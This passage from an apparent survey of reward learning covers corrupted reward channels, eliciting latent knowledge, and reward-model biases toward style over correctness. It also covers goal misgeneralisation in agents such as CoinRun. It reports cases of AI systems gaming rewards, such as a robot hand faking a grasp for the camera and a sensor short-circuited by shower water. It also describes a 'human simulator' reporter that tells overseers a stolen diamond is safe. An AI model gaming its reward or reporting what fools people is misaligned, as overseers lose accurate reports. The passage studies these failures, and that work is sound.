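An earlier result covers any kind of distortion, whether it comes from a rater, a sensor or tampering. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, distinguish the true reward in each state from the reward the agent observes. One of their examples is a household robot that gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. If every true reward function and every distortion is possible, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. For any world in which the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, there is a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r, but a different distortion keeps the observed rewards the same.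 The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other. Its worst-case loss, compared with an agent that knows which world it is in, is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

Few designers believe that every distortion is possible. Everitt and colleagues show that when only a few states distort the reward, an agent can still do almost as badly as possible, even if it treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one. The robot learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, so nothing contradicts the false reading.

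The problem becomes solvable if the agent can learn about a state from other states. Suppose at most q states give false reports. The agent can recover the true reward of any state that it can observe from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. If two states may be faulty, for example, reports from five states are enough because at least three must be right. Everitt and colleagues think this assumption suits faulty sensors better than mistaken people. Five raters who look at the same plastic strawberry from the same distance may all be fooled, and a majority vote would then confirm the mistake.

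### Choices made by mistaken people

Inferring what people want from what they do requires an account of how they choose. Mindermann and Armstrong call this account a planner, meaning a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. Suppose a rater presses the button for every strawberry. Each of the following pairs explains this behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always choose the action with the highest reward | Pressing for strawberries earns 1, anything else 0 |
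| Always choose the action with the lowest reward | Pressing for strawberries earns −1, anything else 0 |
| Press for strawberries whatever the reward is | Everything earns 0 |

For any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour, even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Favouring the simplest pair of planner and reward doesn't help. Mindermann and Armstrong measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any such program also yields the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. The pairs in the table need programs only slightly longer than that, assuming a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

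A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to include the details of human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim that a realistic account is longer rests on this argument and has not been proved.

Yet people regularly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity, and call these normative assumptions. RLHF makes such an assumption when it uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats raters' mistakes as random. The assumption fails for the ten plastic strawberries, because all ten mistakes go the same way.

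Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, tried the assumption that people act sensibly on a simplified picture of their situation. Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, and she doesn't realise that the building is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows the layout will conclude that she prefers fast food. Rane and colleagues instead infer two things at once from her path, her reward function and the layout she has in mind:

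P(reward, layout in mind | path) ∝ P(path | reward, layout in mind) × P(reward, layout in mind)

They tested this on simple mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal, using small notches in the walls to represent the unlocked buildings. In the hardest case, a simulated walker preferred pink but overlooked the notches, so it reached pink in only one maze out of three. A standard method that inferred only the reward gave the wrong preference, yellow, with high confidence, while the joint method correctly gave pink.

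Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70% correctly inferred that the walker preferred pink, and 98% or 99% got each of the other three cases right. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with those of the joint method and at 0.757 with those of the standard one. Each correlation rests on only four cases, so the comparison is weak evidence about how people reason. The instructions had also warned participants that walkers might overlook the notches, a possibility the researchers had built into the joint method. The experiment shows that a learner can account for a person's misunderstanding if it knows which misunderstandings to consider, but a designer seldom has a complete list of what might fool a rater.

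In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue that AI systems and people need to share concepts before they can share values, and link how people learn concepts to the symbol grounding problem. They draw on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and no amount of pointing would settle which.

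Quine's ambiguity between a rabbit and undetached rabbit parts is as harmless as reward shaping, because an AI rewarded for producing one would always produce the other too. The ambiguity between a real strawberry and a plastic one is dangerous because either can appear without the other, but this also means that a good enough test can tell them apart.

### Translating or simulating

A capable AI may know that the strawberry is plastic, so the designer could try asking it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study how to get an honest answer. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. If a burglar is going to swap the diamond for a fake, the predictor has to represent the swap somehow to forecast the picture correctly. Another part, the reporter,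 reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?"

People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well:

- The **direct translator** converts what the predictor knows into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every position in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it lies inside the vault.
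- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that answer.

The two reporters agree whenever people can tell what happened. If people get some of the training answers wrong, the simulator fits better because it copies the mistakes, just as the rater's belief fitted the ten plastic strawberries. If people get every answer right, both reporters fit equally well. On a new plan that would fool any human observer, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

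Christiano and colleagues use a game to look for a training method that favors the intended concept over the simulator. One side proposes a method, and the other looks for a situation in which that method still produces the simulator.

| Proposal | How the simulator could survive |
|---|---|
| The person who set up the tampering supplies the answers | It simulates a very thorough observer, who would spot any trick a person could devise |
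| AI assistants teach people more before they answer | The predictor may still know things that nobody can explain to people at a reasonable cost |
| Training penalises complicated reporters | Translation gets more complicated as the predictor grows, while a model of a person stays the same size |
| Training penalises reporters that rely on the predicted video, because the predictor works out the diamond's fate first | If a burglar fakes the video feed before deciding whether to steal, what people will believe is settled before what happens |

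*ELK prize results* describes another attempt, which rewards reporters whose answers are hard to predict. A simulator could earn this reward by choosing at random among the possibilities that fit the video.

These counterexamples don't show that a proposal is likely to fail. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor thinks, so they reject a proposal if they can conceive of a single case where it fails. They find it plausible that even the simplest method would produce a direct translator in practice, because the predictor has already worked out what is going on. They hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, but Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024.

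### Better labels, questions and simplicity

Better evidence can reverse the odds in the strawberry example. Suppose an inspector cuts open each of the ten plastic strawberries and corrects its label. The labels now favour "it is a strawberry" over "it looks like a strawberry to the rater" by the same factor of 99¹⁰. They don't favour it over "an inspector with a knife would call it a strawberry", but the inspector would be much harder for the AI to fool than the rater, and for fruit the difference between these two concepts hardly matters. It matters more for the vault, where the AI's plans may be too complicated for any inspector to follow.

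The AI could also ask what the designer meant. Yudkowsky warns that it should ask in words, not by experiment. If it makes a plastic strawberry to see whether that counts, the rater will be fooled and press the button, and the AI will conclude that plastic is fine. If it presses the button itself, the result will favour the hypothesis that only the button matters. A question such as "Do you want a real strawberry, or something that looks like one?" avoids both problems, and current language models can ask it. The answer helps only if "real" means the same thing to the AI as to the designer, and if the AI has no reason to manipulate the reply.

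Yudkowsky also suggests making the AI conservative, so that it achieves its goal much as people did in training. If they always bought the fruit at a certain supermarket, the AI would go there and buy the same brand. This avoids having to choose a concept, but it also rules out anything new.

How much a preference for simplicity favors the intended concept depends on what the learner already knows. Suppose the learner's prior halves a concept's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. The ten cases in which the rater was fooled provide log₂(99¹⁰), or about 66, bits of evidence for "the rater thinks it is a strawberry." "It is a strawberry" would still be more probable if describing the rater's judgment took more than 66 extra bits. A learner starting from scratch would need far more than that to describe human eyesight and beliefs. But a language model has already learned a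 lot about what people believe, so it may need only a few extra bits to describe "what the rater thinks."

A designer could instead forbid the AI to include the rater in its concept of a strawberry. Yudkowsky worries that the AI might then define a strawberry by such an elaborate combination of colour, gloss and shape that the definition still amounts to a model of what fools people. He doesn't think this is impossible to prevent. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016), he proposes the test of building an algorithm that could fake its own camera image but pursues the real object anyway.

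### Natural categories

A learner might also prefer some concepts because they match divisions in the world itself. The philosopher David Lewis suggested this in the 1980s in reply to Putnam's argument that the truth of sentences cannot fix what words refer to. Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, and that the best interpretation of a language assigns natural properties to its words where it can. Philosophers now call this idea reference magnetism. Putnam's permuted interpretations do poorly by this standard. For example, ranking the insulting letter as kinder than the courteous one matches no natural difference between them.

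John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, makes a similar claim about learning systems, known as the natural abstraction hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, many different learners will arrive at the same high-level concepts because those concepts summarise patterns that are useful for prediction. His example in *The Pointers Problem* is a tree, since even an alien with a very different view of the world could notice that examining one tree gives information about others.

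Strawberries form a natural category. They share a smell, a genome and a tendency to rot, so you can learn about the rest by studying one. A category that also included plastic copies would predict much less. But the rater's belief that something is a strawberry is a natural category too, since people's beliefs predict what they buy, what they say and which buttons they press. A learner that favors natural categories would rule out a concept such as "a strawberry, or a scarf when there is a banana peel on the floor", but it would have no clear reason to prefer "is a strawberry" to "the rater believes it is a strawberry".

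The experiments comparing text and image models gave only mixed evidence of shared categories. "Strawberry" may be coarse enough for both kinds of model to share, but it is unclear whether an alien would notice politeness as a pattern.

### Concepts with nothing behind them

*The Pointers Problem* questions an assumption behind the strawberry case, that the designer's concept matches something in the world. People mostly care about things they infer rather than sense, such as trees or the happiness of people they will never meet. They want those people to be happy, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing it. But their own world model defines the things they care about, and that model may be wrong. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. The person doesn't want to be tricked into thinking that ghosts are happy, but there are no ghosts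 to make happy.

An AI that adopts a person's world model will make bad predictions, but if it uses a better model, the things the person values may not appear in it. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the concepts in the person's model, and what "correspond" means. Christiano and colleagues face the same difficulty if the predictor's world model contains nothing like a diamond.

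An AI can face this problem with its own goals when it learns more about the world. Peter de Blanc described such cases in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's goal assigns values to the states in its world model, so the goal no longer applies to anything if a better model replaces the old one. De Blanc proposed translating between the models so that matched states behave as similarly as possible. For instance, if a new state behaves like a mixture of 80% "warm room", worth 10, and 20% "cold room", worth 0, the agent would value it at 8.

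An AI should sometimes be able to translate its goal when its model of the world changes. Many eighteenth-century scientists thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, which flowed from hot things to cold ones. If an AI built then to keep plenty of caloric in a room later learned that no such fluid exists, it could go on warming the room, because heat behaves much as caloric was supposed to. An AI built to keep ghosts happy could not translate its goal this way, because nothing in its new model would behave like a happy ghost.

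## Whether reward models follow the concept when its correlates are separated from it

A designer can test whether a reward model's scores depend on correctness because there are correct answers to test it with, which isn't true of a concept like the happiness of ghosts. Showing that correct answers usually score higher isn't enough, because they may also be longer, tidier or more confident. To separate correctness from length, the designer has to make two separate changes to a correct answer. The first is to pad it without adding any claims, so that only its length changes. The second is to replace it with a wrong answer of the same length. If the score depends on correctness, the replacement will change it much more than the padding does.

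Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and two reward models give these made-up scores to four answers:

| Answer | Model that follows correctness | Model that follows length |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, long | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Wrong, short | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Wrong, long | 0.7 | 2.8 |

Correcting a wrong answer raises its score by 2.5 points in the middle column and 0.2 in the right one, while lengthening an answer raises it by 0.2 and 2.0. Both models would look good on data in which the correct answers are long and the wrong ones short. By the Bradley-Terry formula, they give the long correct answer a 94% and a 90% chance of beating the short wrong one. But when a short correct answer is compared with a long wrong one, the correct answer's chances are 91% and 14%.

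Several measures use this idea. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how much the winning answer's lead changes when a rewrite neutralises the answer's formatting, wordiness or tone. With the scores above, shortening the long correct answer cuts its lead over the short wrong one from 2.7 to 2.5 in one model and from 2.2 to 0.2 in the other. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a trait to the low-scoring answer and removes it from the high-scoring one.

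It is hard to change one feature of an answer without changing others, since a longer answer usually contains more information and the rewriting program makes unintended changes. To limit the second problem, *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) compares a rewritten answer with a shortened version of the same rewrite, so that both have been through the program.

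### Early failures

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's comparisons of video clips to train a robot hand to grasp objects. Instead of taking hold of an object, the hand learned to move in front of it, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the people comparing clips judge depth.

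The reward model may have learned exactly what the evaluators' choices contained. The evaluators approved clips that only looked like grasping, so the error was already in the labels, and the fix was to give them a better view without changing the learning method. Christiano, Leike and colleagues report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that, with this method, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, so the reward model had to extrapolate to the rest.

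A reward model can fail to extrapolate even when no evaluator is fooled. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three simulated robot tasks and generated comparisons from each task's predefined reward function. For each task, they fitted a network to about 52,000 comparisons, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

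| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the network learned to give more reward for a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth. This distance is 10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and −10 when it is 10 cm behind. Nearly all the recorded movements approached from the front, where lowering the signed distance also brings the spoon closer to the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, and the learned reward scored this above successful feeding. New comparisons from the same recordings could not reveal the mistake, because they hardly ever included a spoon behind the head.

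In language models, the best-known correlate is length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a finding by Singhal and colleagues that the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of the comparisons in open preference datasets, and that reward models trained on these datasets amplify this mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score. The link still appears in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), which reports a rank correlation of 0.34 between answer length and the scores of an ordinary reward model, where 1 would be a perfect match. This correlation alone doesn't show that the model rewards length itself, since some long answers are long because they are thorough.

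### Right answers in the wrong style

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran the test on a large scale in *RM-Bench*, using 1,327 prompts about general knowledge, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt had a right and a wrong answer, and they produced each answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The right answer has the richer style in the Easy comparisons, the styles match in the Normal ones, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the Hard ones.

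One of their examples concerns Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until someone looks. A reward model gave 4.48 to an answer that correctly named the principle as superposition and 4.47 to the same answer with "entanglement" instead. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66, a change 19 times as large as the one caused by the mistake.

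A reward model that followed only style would get 100% of the Easy comparisons right, 50% of the Normal ones and none of the Hard ones, while one that followed only correctness would do equally well on all three. The best overall model in 2024 scored 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6%, so it followed both. On the Hard comparisons in mathematics and code, it scored 28.4% and 30.7%, well below chance.

High Hard accuracy doesn't prove that a model follows correctness, because a model that penalises long answers will also score well on Hard. SOLAR, a chat model that can also serve as a reward model, had the highest Hard accuracy of the 20 leading models (69.4%) but scored only 57.5% on Easy.

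Two later projects tried to reduce the influence of style. Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how each training comparison affected a reward model's results on the three kinds of test. They then reweighted the comparisons to make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, and retrained it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a much larger effort, in which people and language models together checked 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million. An experimental version also used discarded comparisons with their labels reversed.

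A rough calculation separates the effects of correctness and style. It converts each accuracy p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. The log-odds for Normal measure the effect of correctness, and half the gap in log-odds between Easy and Hard measures the effect of style. The last two columns are new calculations from the published accuracies.

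| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Effect of correctness | Effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall in 2024 | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| SOLAR | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, before reweighting | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, after reweighting | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, smallest | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
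| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion weights | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, experimental | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 3.4 | 0.5 |

Reweighting cut the effect of style by about two thirds but left the model no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The best Skywork models still respond to style, but correctness affects their scores several times as much. A language model acting as judge can do about as well. *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives such a judge a packaged evaluation procedure, reports averaging 91.5% on the same benchmark, against 92.8% for the Skywork model with 8 billion weights.

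### Other concepts and other correlates

A reward model that resists style can still fail to pick the answer that follows instructions. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly gives reward models one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. Some of its 1,865 prompts contain precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, and a program checks whether each answer complies. On these prompts, the experimental Skywork model, which scored 93.5% on the Hard comparisons, picked the compliant answer only 67.8% of the time.

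The benchmark also has questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". These vary the answer while the concept stays fixed. A reward model that scores red 4.0, green 3.8 and brown 1.0 passes, because the gap between the worst right answer and the best wrong one (2.8) is larger than the spread among the right ones (0.2). A model that scored green 2.0 instead would still rank the answers correctly, but its arbitrary preference for red over green (2.0) would be larger than its preference for green over brown (1.0).

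Some correlates are accidents of how a dataset was built. In the mathematics part of an earlier benchmark, every correct solution had its final answer in a box and every wrong one had it under a heading. When Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) swapped the two formats in *reWordBench*, one leading reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. Its original accuracy had depended partly on the format, though 73% is still far better than chance.

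The swap was one of 28 changes that should not affect the ranking of two answers. Others included typing errors, paraphrases, and comments reading "bad" after each line of a correct program and "good" after each line of a faulty one. Both large and small reward models lost accuracy, as did language models acting as judges. Wu and colleagues usually applied the same change to both answers and checked only whether the ranking stayed the same, because a change such as adding quotation marks might make an answer slightly worse.

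They also trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases. For an answer y with a human score s and a paraphrase y′, the training penalty is

(r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(y′))²

where α sets the importance of consistency. With α = 10, an answer that scores exactly as it should but one point above its paraphrase incurs a penalty of 10. On ordinary chat, the average loss of accuracy under the 28 changes fell from 15.3 points to 7.9, at the price of three points on the unaltered examples. More surprisingly, the training helped about as much against changes that had nothing to do with paraphrasing.

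A reward model that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly consistent, so consistency alone is not enough. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), therefore trains on altered examples in which the model has to score two answers differently if they differ in a quality that matters, and treat them as tied if they differ only on the surface. Someone still has to decide which qualities matter, and the list of surface traits keeps growing. A benchmark used in *BiasReducer* (2026) tests for length, appeals to authority, beauty, assertiveness, flattery, sentiment and concreteness.

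### A judge that followed correctness without being asked to

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the two-by-two table above. A small language model answered questions, and a stronger one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judged whether it had written each answer itself. The small model's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the judge identified the answer as its own. The judge's instructions did not tell it to consider correctness, yet training on this reward raised the small model's accuracy by 5 to 13 percentage points in all four subjects tested.

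To find out why, the researchers took 100 correct answers in each subject and made three more versions of each. The first contained a small error introduced by a fixed rule, such as reversing the sort order in a database query. The second added a harmless opening line, and the third had both changes. The effects below are average changes in the logarithm of the judge's probability.

| Subject | Effect of the error | Effect of the opening line | Correct version scored higher |
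|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 1.25 | 0.67 | 91.5% |
| Mathematics | 2.51 | 0.78 | 98.0% |
| Programming | 2.81 | 0.60 | 95.0% |
| Database queries | 4.28 | 0.57 | 100% |

On this scale, an error in a database query typically divided the probability by about 72 (e^4.28 ≈ 72), while the opening line changed it by a factor of less than 2. For common sense, the two factors were much closer, at about 3.5 and 2.

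According to the paper, the rule changed only the final answer in common sense and mathematics, so that answer contradicted the reasoning before it. The judge may have detected the contradiction without being able to identify the right answer. A single opening line is also a weak test of how style affects the judge, and a long, confident wrong answer might have done better with it.

The experiment reverses the usual roles of concept and correlate. The judge was asked about authorship, and correctness was only a correlate, because the judge's own answers tended to be correct. Anyone who wanted to detect authorship would find this judge biased towards correct answers. The same scores can therefore be reliable or biased depending on what the designer wanted them to measure.

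Model judges are not always this discerning, and some have rewarded answers with no content at all.

### Rewards computed from images

A robot's reward often has to be computed from camera images. A model such as CLIP, which was trained to match photographs with captions, can do this without new labels. It converts the camera image and a written goal, such as "a clean kitchen", into vectors, and their cosine similarity serves as the reward. If a picture of a tidy kitchen scores 0.30 and a picture of a messy one scores 0.22 (made-up figures), training will push the robot towards whatever produces pictures like the first.

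CLIP's score for how well a caption matches a picture depends on whatever features linked the two in its training data, including writing in the picture. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified it as an iPod. The label changed a correlate but not the fruit, so CLIP followed the correlate instead of the concept. A robot rewarded by this score might likewise find that a sign reading "clean" on a dirty worktop raises its reward.

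The robot hand from 2017 illustrates how a reward model can fail because it lacks information about the scene, even if its concept of grasping is correct. If a hand in front of a cup and a hand around it produce the same picture, any reward computed from that picture alone is the same for both. Video helps when later frames show whether the cup rises with the hand, and a second camera helps by adding a viewpoint.

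### Inside reward models

Benchmarks test the correlates that their designers thought of. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for unexpected ones. They had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabularies, up to 256,000 per model, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

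If the scores followed the question, a good answer for the best thing ever should be a bad answer for the worst thing ever. Most tokens scored poorly on both questions, and many scored well on only one, but a few scored well on both, including "depends" and "impossible". Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers controlled for how positive or negative the words were, although a word's frequency has little to do with whether it names the best or worst thing ever.

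Christian and colleagues also compared the models' rankings of some 7,500 things, people and ideas with rankings from a website where visitors choose between pairs of them. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.29, which means that model and visitors agreed on roughly 64% of pairs. Two reward models agreed on about 77%. The visitors were not a representative sample and also saw pictures, so some disagreement was inevitable.

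The gap for "Black people" is harder to excuse. Visitors ranked the term around 200th, whereas the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers may have taught the models to give lower scores to words that often occur in hostile text. If so, the models were meant to penalize harm but learned to penalize a correlate of it, the mention of a group that people often insult.

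Many of these tendencies come from the language model a reward model is built on. In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) built reward models on two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using the same comparisons and training settings. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based models gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The probabilities that the original language models gave these words already differed in the same way.

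Training on comparisons narrowed the gap between the two reward models, but slowly. With about 77,000 comparisons, the models moved closer early in training and then stopped converging. It took roughly 100,000 to largely remove the difference, and a separate pair of models, trained with a method that preserves more of the original network, still differed strongly after more than 630,000. Few of the comparisons can have been about whether freedom is greater than love. When the labels don't cover a case, the choice depends on what the learner started with, as in the strawberry example, where the AI had never been shown a plastic one.

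Other researchers intervene on the network's internal activity. Wang and colleagues' method, SteerRM, uses sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that re-describe a model's activity as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can interpret many of them. Adjusting features linked to style raised one reward model's Hard accuracy by 10.3 points without retraining. Easy accuracy fell by 5.5 points and Normal accuracy hardly changed, much as with reweighting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts individual neurons instead, and reports less reliance on length and exclamation marks without the usual drop in accuracy on examples where the better answer also has the richer style.

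If researchers can reduce a reward model's response to style without changing its response to correctness, the two responses must be at least partly separate inside the model. The score then combines them in proportions the designer didn't choose.

### A missing concept or an ordinary mistake

A reward model that scores a long wrong answer too highly may track only features that usually accompany correctness, such as length. Or it may track correctness but sometimes misjudge it, just as a teacher who knows what a good essay is may still give neat essays higher marks.

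A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how a correlate can gain influence even when the concept is available. The simulated people care only about an answer's content. The fitted reward receives a noisy measurement of content and the answer's exact length, and better answers tend to be longer because content and length share a cause. Standard regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, although nobody values it. The regression is working properly, because length is real evidence about content when content is measured imprecisely. The weight becomes a problem when a language model makes its answers longer without improving them.

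On this account, reward models should rely on correlates most where quality is hardest to judge. The RM-Bench results mostly fit this prediction. The best model of 2024 averaged 95.7% on safety, where a refusal is easy to tell from harmful instructions, but 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code, where one wrong step can make a long solution incorrect. The Skywork models that were best at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in matched styles also relied less on style.

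The robot that fed the back of a patient's head doesn't fit this account. Its network had every measurement it needed, and the comparisons came from the true reward. But the network began with no concept of feeding and had only the comparisons to learn from, and a signed distance predicted those almost perfectly. This case is much better evidence of a missing concept, but reward models for text start from language models that have already learned a great deal about right and wrong answers.

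Three results help to decide between the explanations for these newer models. The best Skywork models reach 95% and 97% accuracy when styles match, and because length and layout don't favour the right answer in that case, the accuracy must come from something closer to content. The judge asked only about authorship responded strongly to small errors, which would be hard to explain if it had no information about them. Finally, training a reward model on paraphrases also protected it against quite different changes. If the model had only learned a list of separate correlates, removing its reliance on one should have done little to reduce its reliance on the others.

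A more direct test would be to ask the underlying language model whether the answer is correct in cases where the reward model's score is wrong. If it replies correctly, the concept was available but the score did not reflect it. If it doesn't, better comparisons may not help much, and the designer needs a more capable model or a way to check the answer.

Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would be little evidence that a reward model follows truth rather than what people believe. Liu and colleagues had human annotators verify the general-knowledge answers, and Malik and colleagues labelled factual answers according to whether two language models agreed. A popular myth could pass both checks. The mathematics and code questions are safer because a known solution or a program's tests determine the correct answer. To test the myth about body heat, a benchmark would need raters who believed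 the myth and a label based on measurements of heat loss.

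## Whether a trained agent pursues the concept it was rewarded for

A reward model that passed every such test would still only supply scores. Developers use those scores to train a separate network, the agent, which can learn the wrong aim even from correct rewards if pursuing that aim earned the same rewards throughout training as pursuing the intended one would have.

The reward function also doesn't evaluate a new plan when an agent first considers it. Many agents consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that these agents generally judge complicated plans by the critic's predictions. Training brings those predictions close to the true reward in familiar situations, but they may be far off for an unfamiliar plan. The reward function can correct them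 only after the agent has carried out the plan.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which always stood next to a wall at the right-hand end, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

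Counting how often the agent ignored the coin is hard because anything that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and holes. In one level, the agent reached the right wall and kept jumping there, with the coin in plain view behind it.

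Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin moved in some levels. Moving it in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often reduced it further. At 2%, an agent that only ran right would miss less than 1% of the available reward. In 1,000 levels, 20 would have a moved coin, and going by the 55.50% figure, the agent would hit about 11 of those by accident and miss about nine.

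A few training cases that distinguish the goal from its correlate are not always enough to make an agent pursue the goal. In another game, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze during training, and the trained agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a small area around the corner during training, the rewards distinguished the cheese from the corner, but the agent still relied on location until the area was quite large. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents favour correlates that are easier to learn than the goal or that come up more often.

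Sometimes only the designer can say whether the agent went wrong. One agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then, given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had favoured lines over yellow things. Langosco and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

The actor and the critic in CoinRun learned different correlates: the actor learned to go right, while the critic learned to value the wall at the end of the level. Across 950 images, the critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's predictions were highest just in front of the wall, but the actor ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

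Armstrong and colleagues also tried to repair the agent without giving it any rewards in the new levels. Their proprietary algorithm used unlabelled images from those levels to produce two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand side. A person could then pick the correct candidate by comparing one picture for each. After one such choice and further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. A cautious version, which pursued the average of the two candidates without human input, got it in 65.42%. This approach resembles Armstrong's earlier suggestion that an AI trained on videos of happy humans should keep both of its possible objectives.

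### An agent that followed the wrong guide

An agent can keep pursuing the wrong goal even while it observes the penalties it receives. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow that partner.

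The researchers then replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner, collecting penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included its past rewards. It did so badly because it was still good at following. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it just got stuck.

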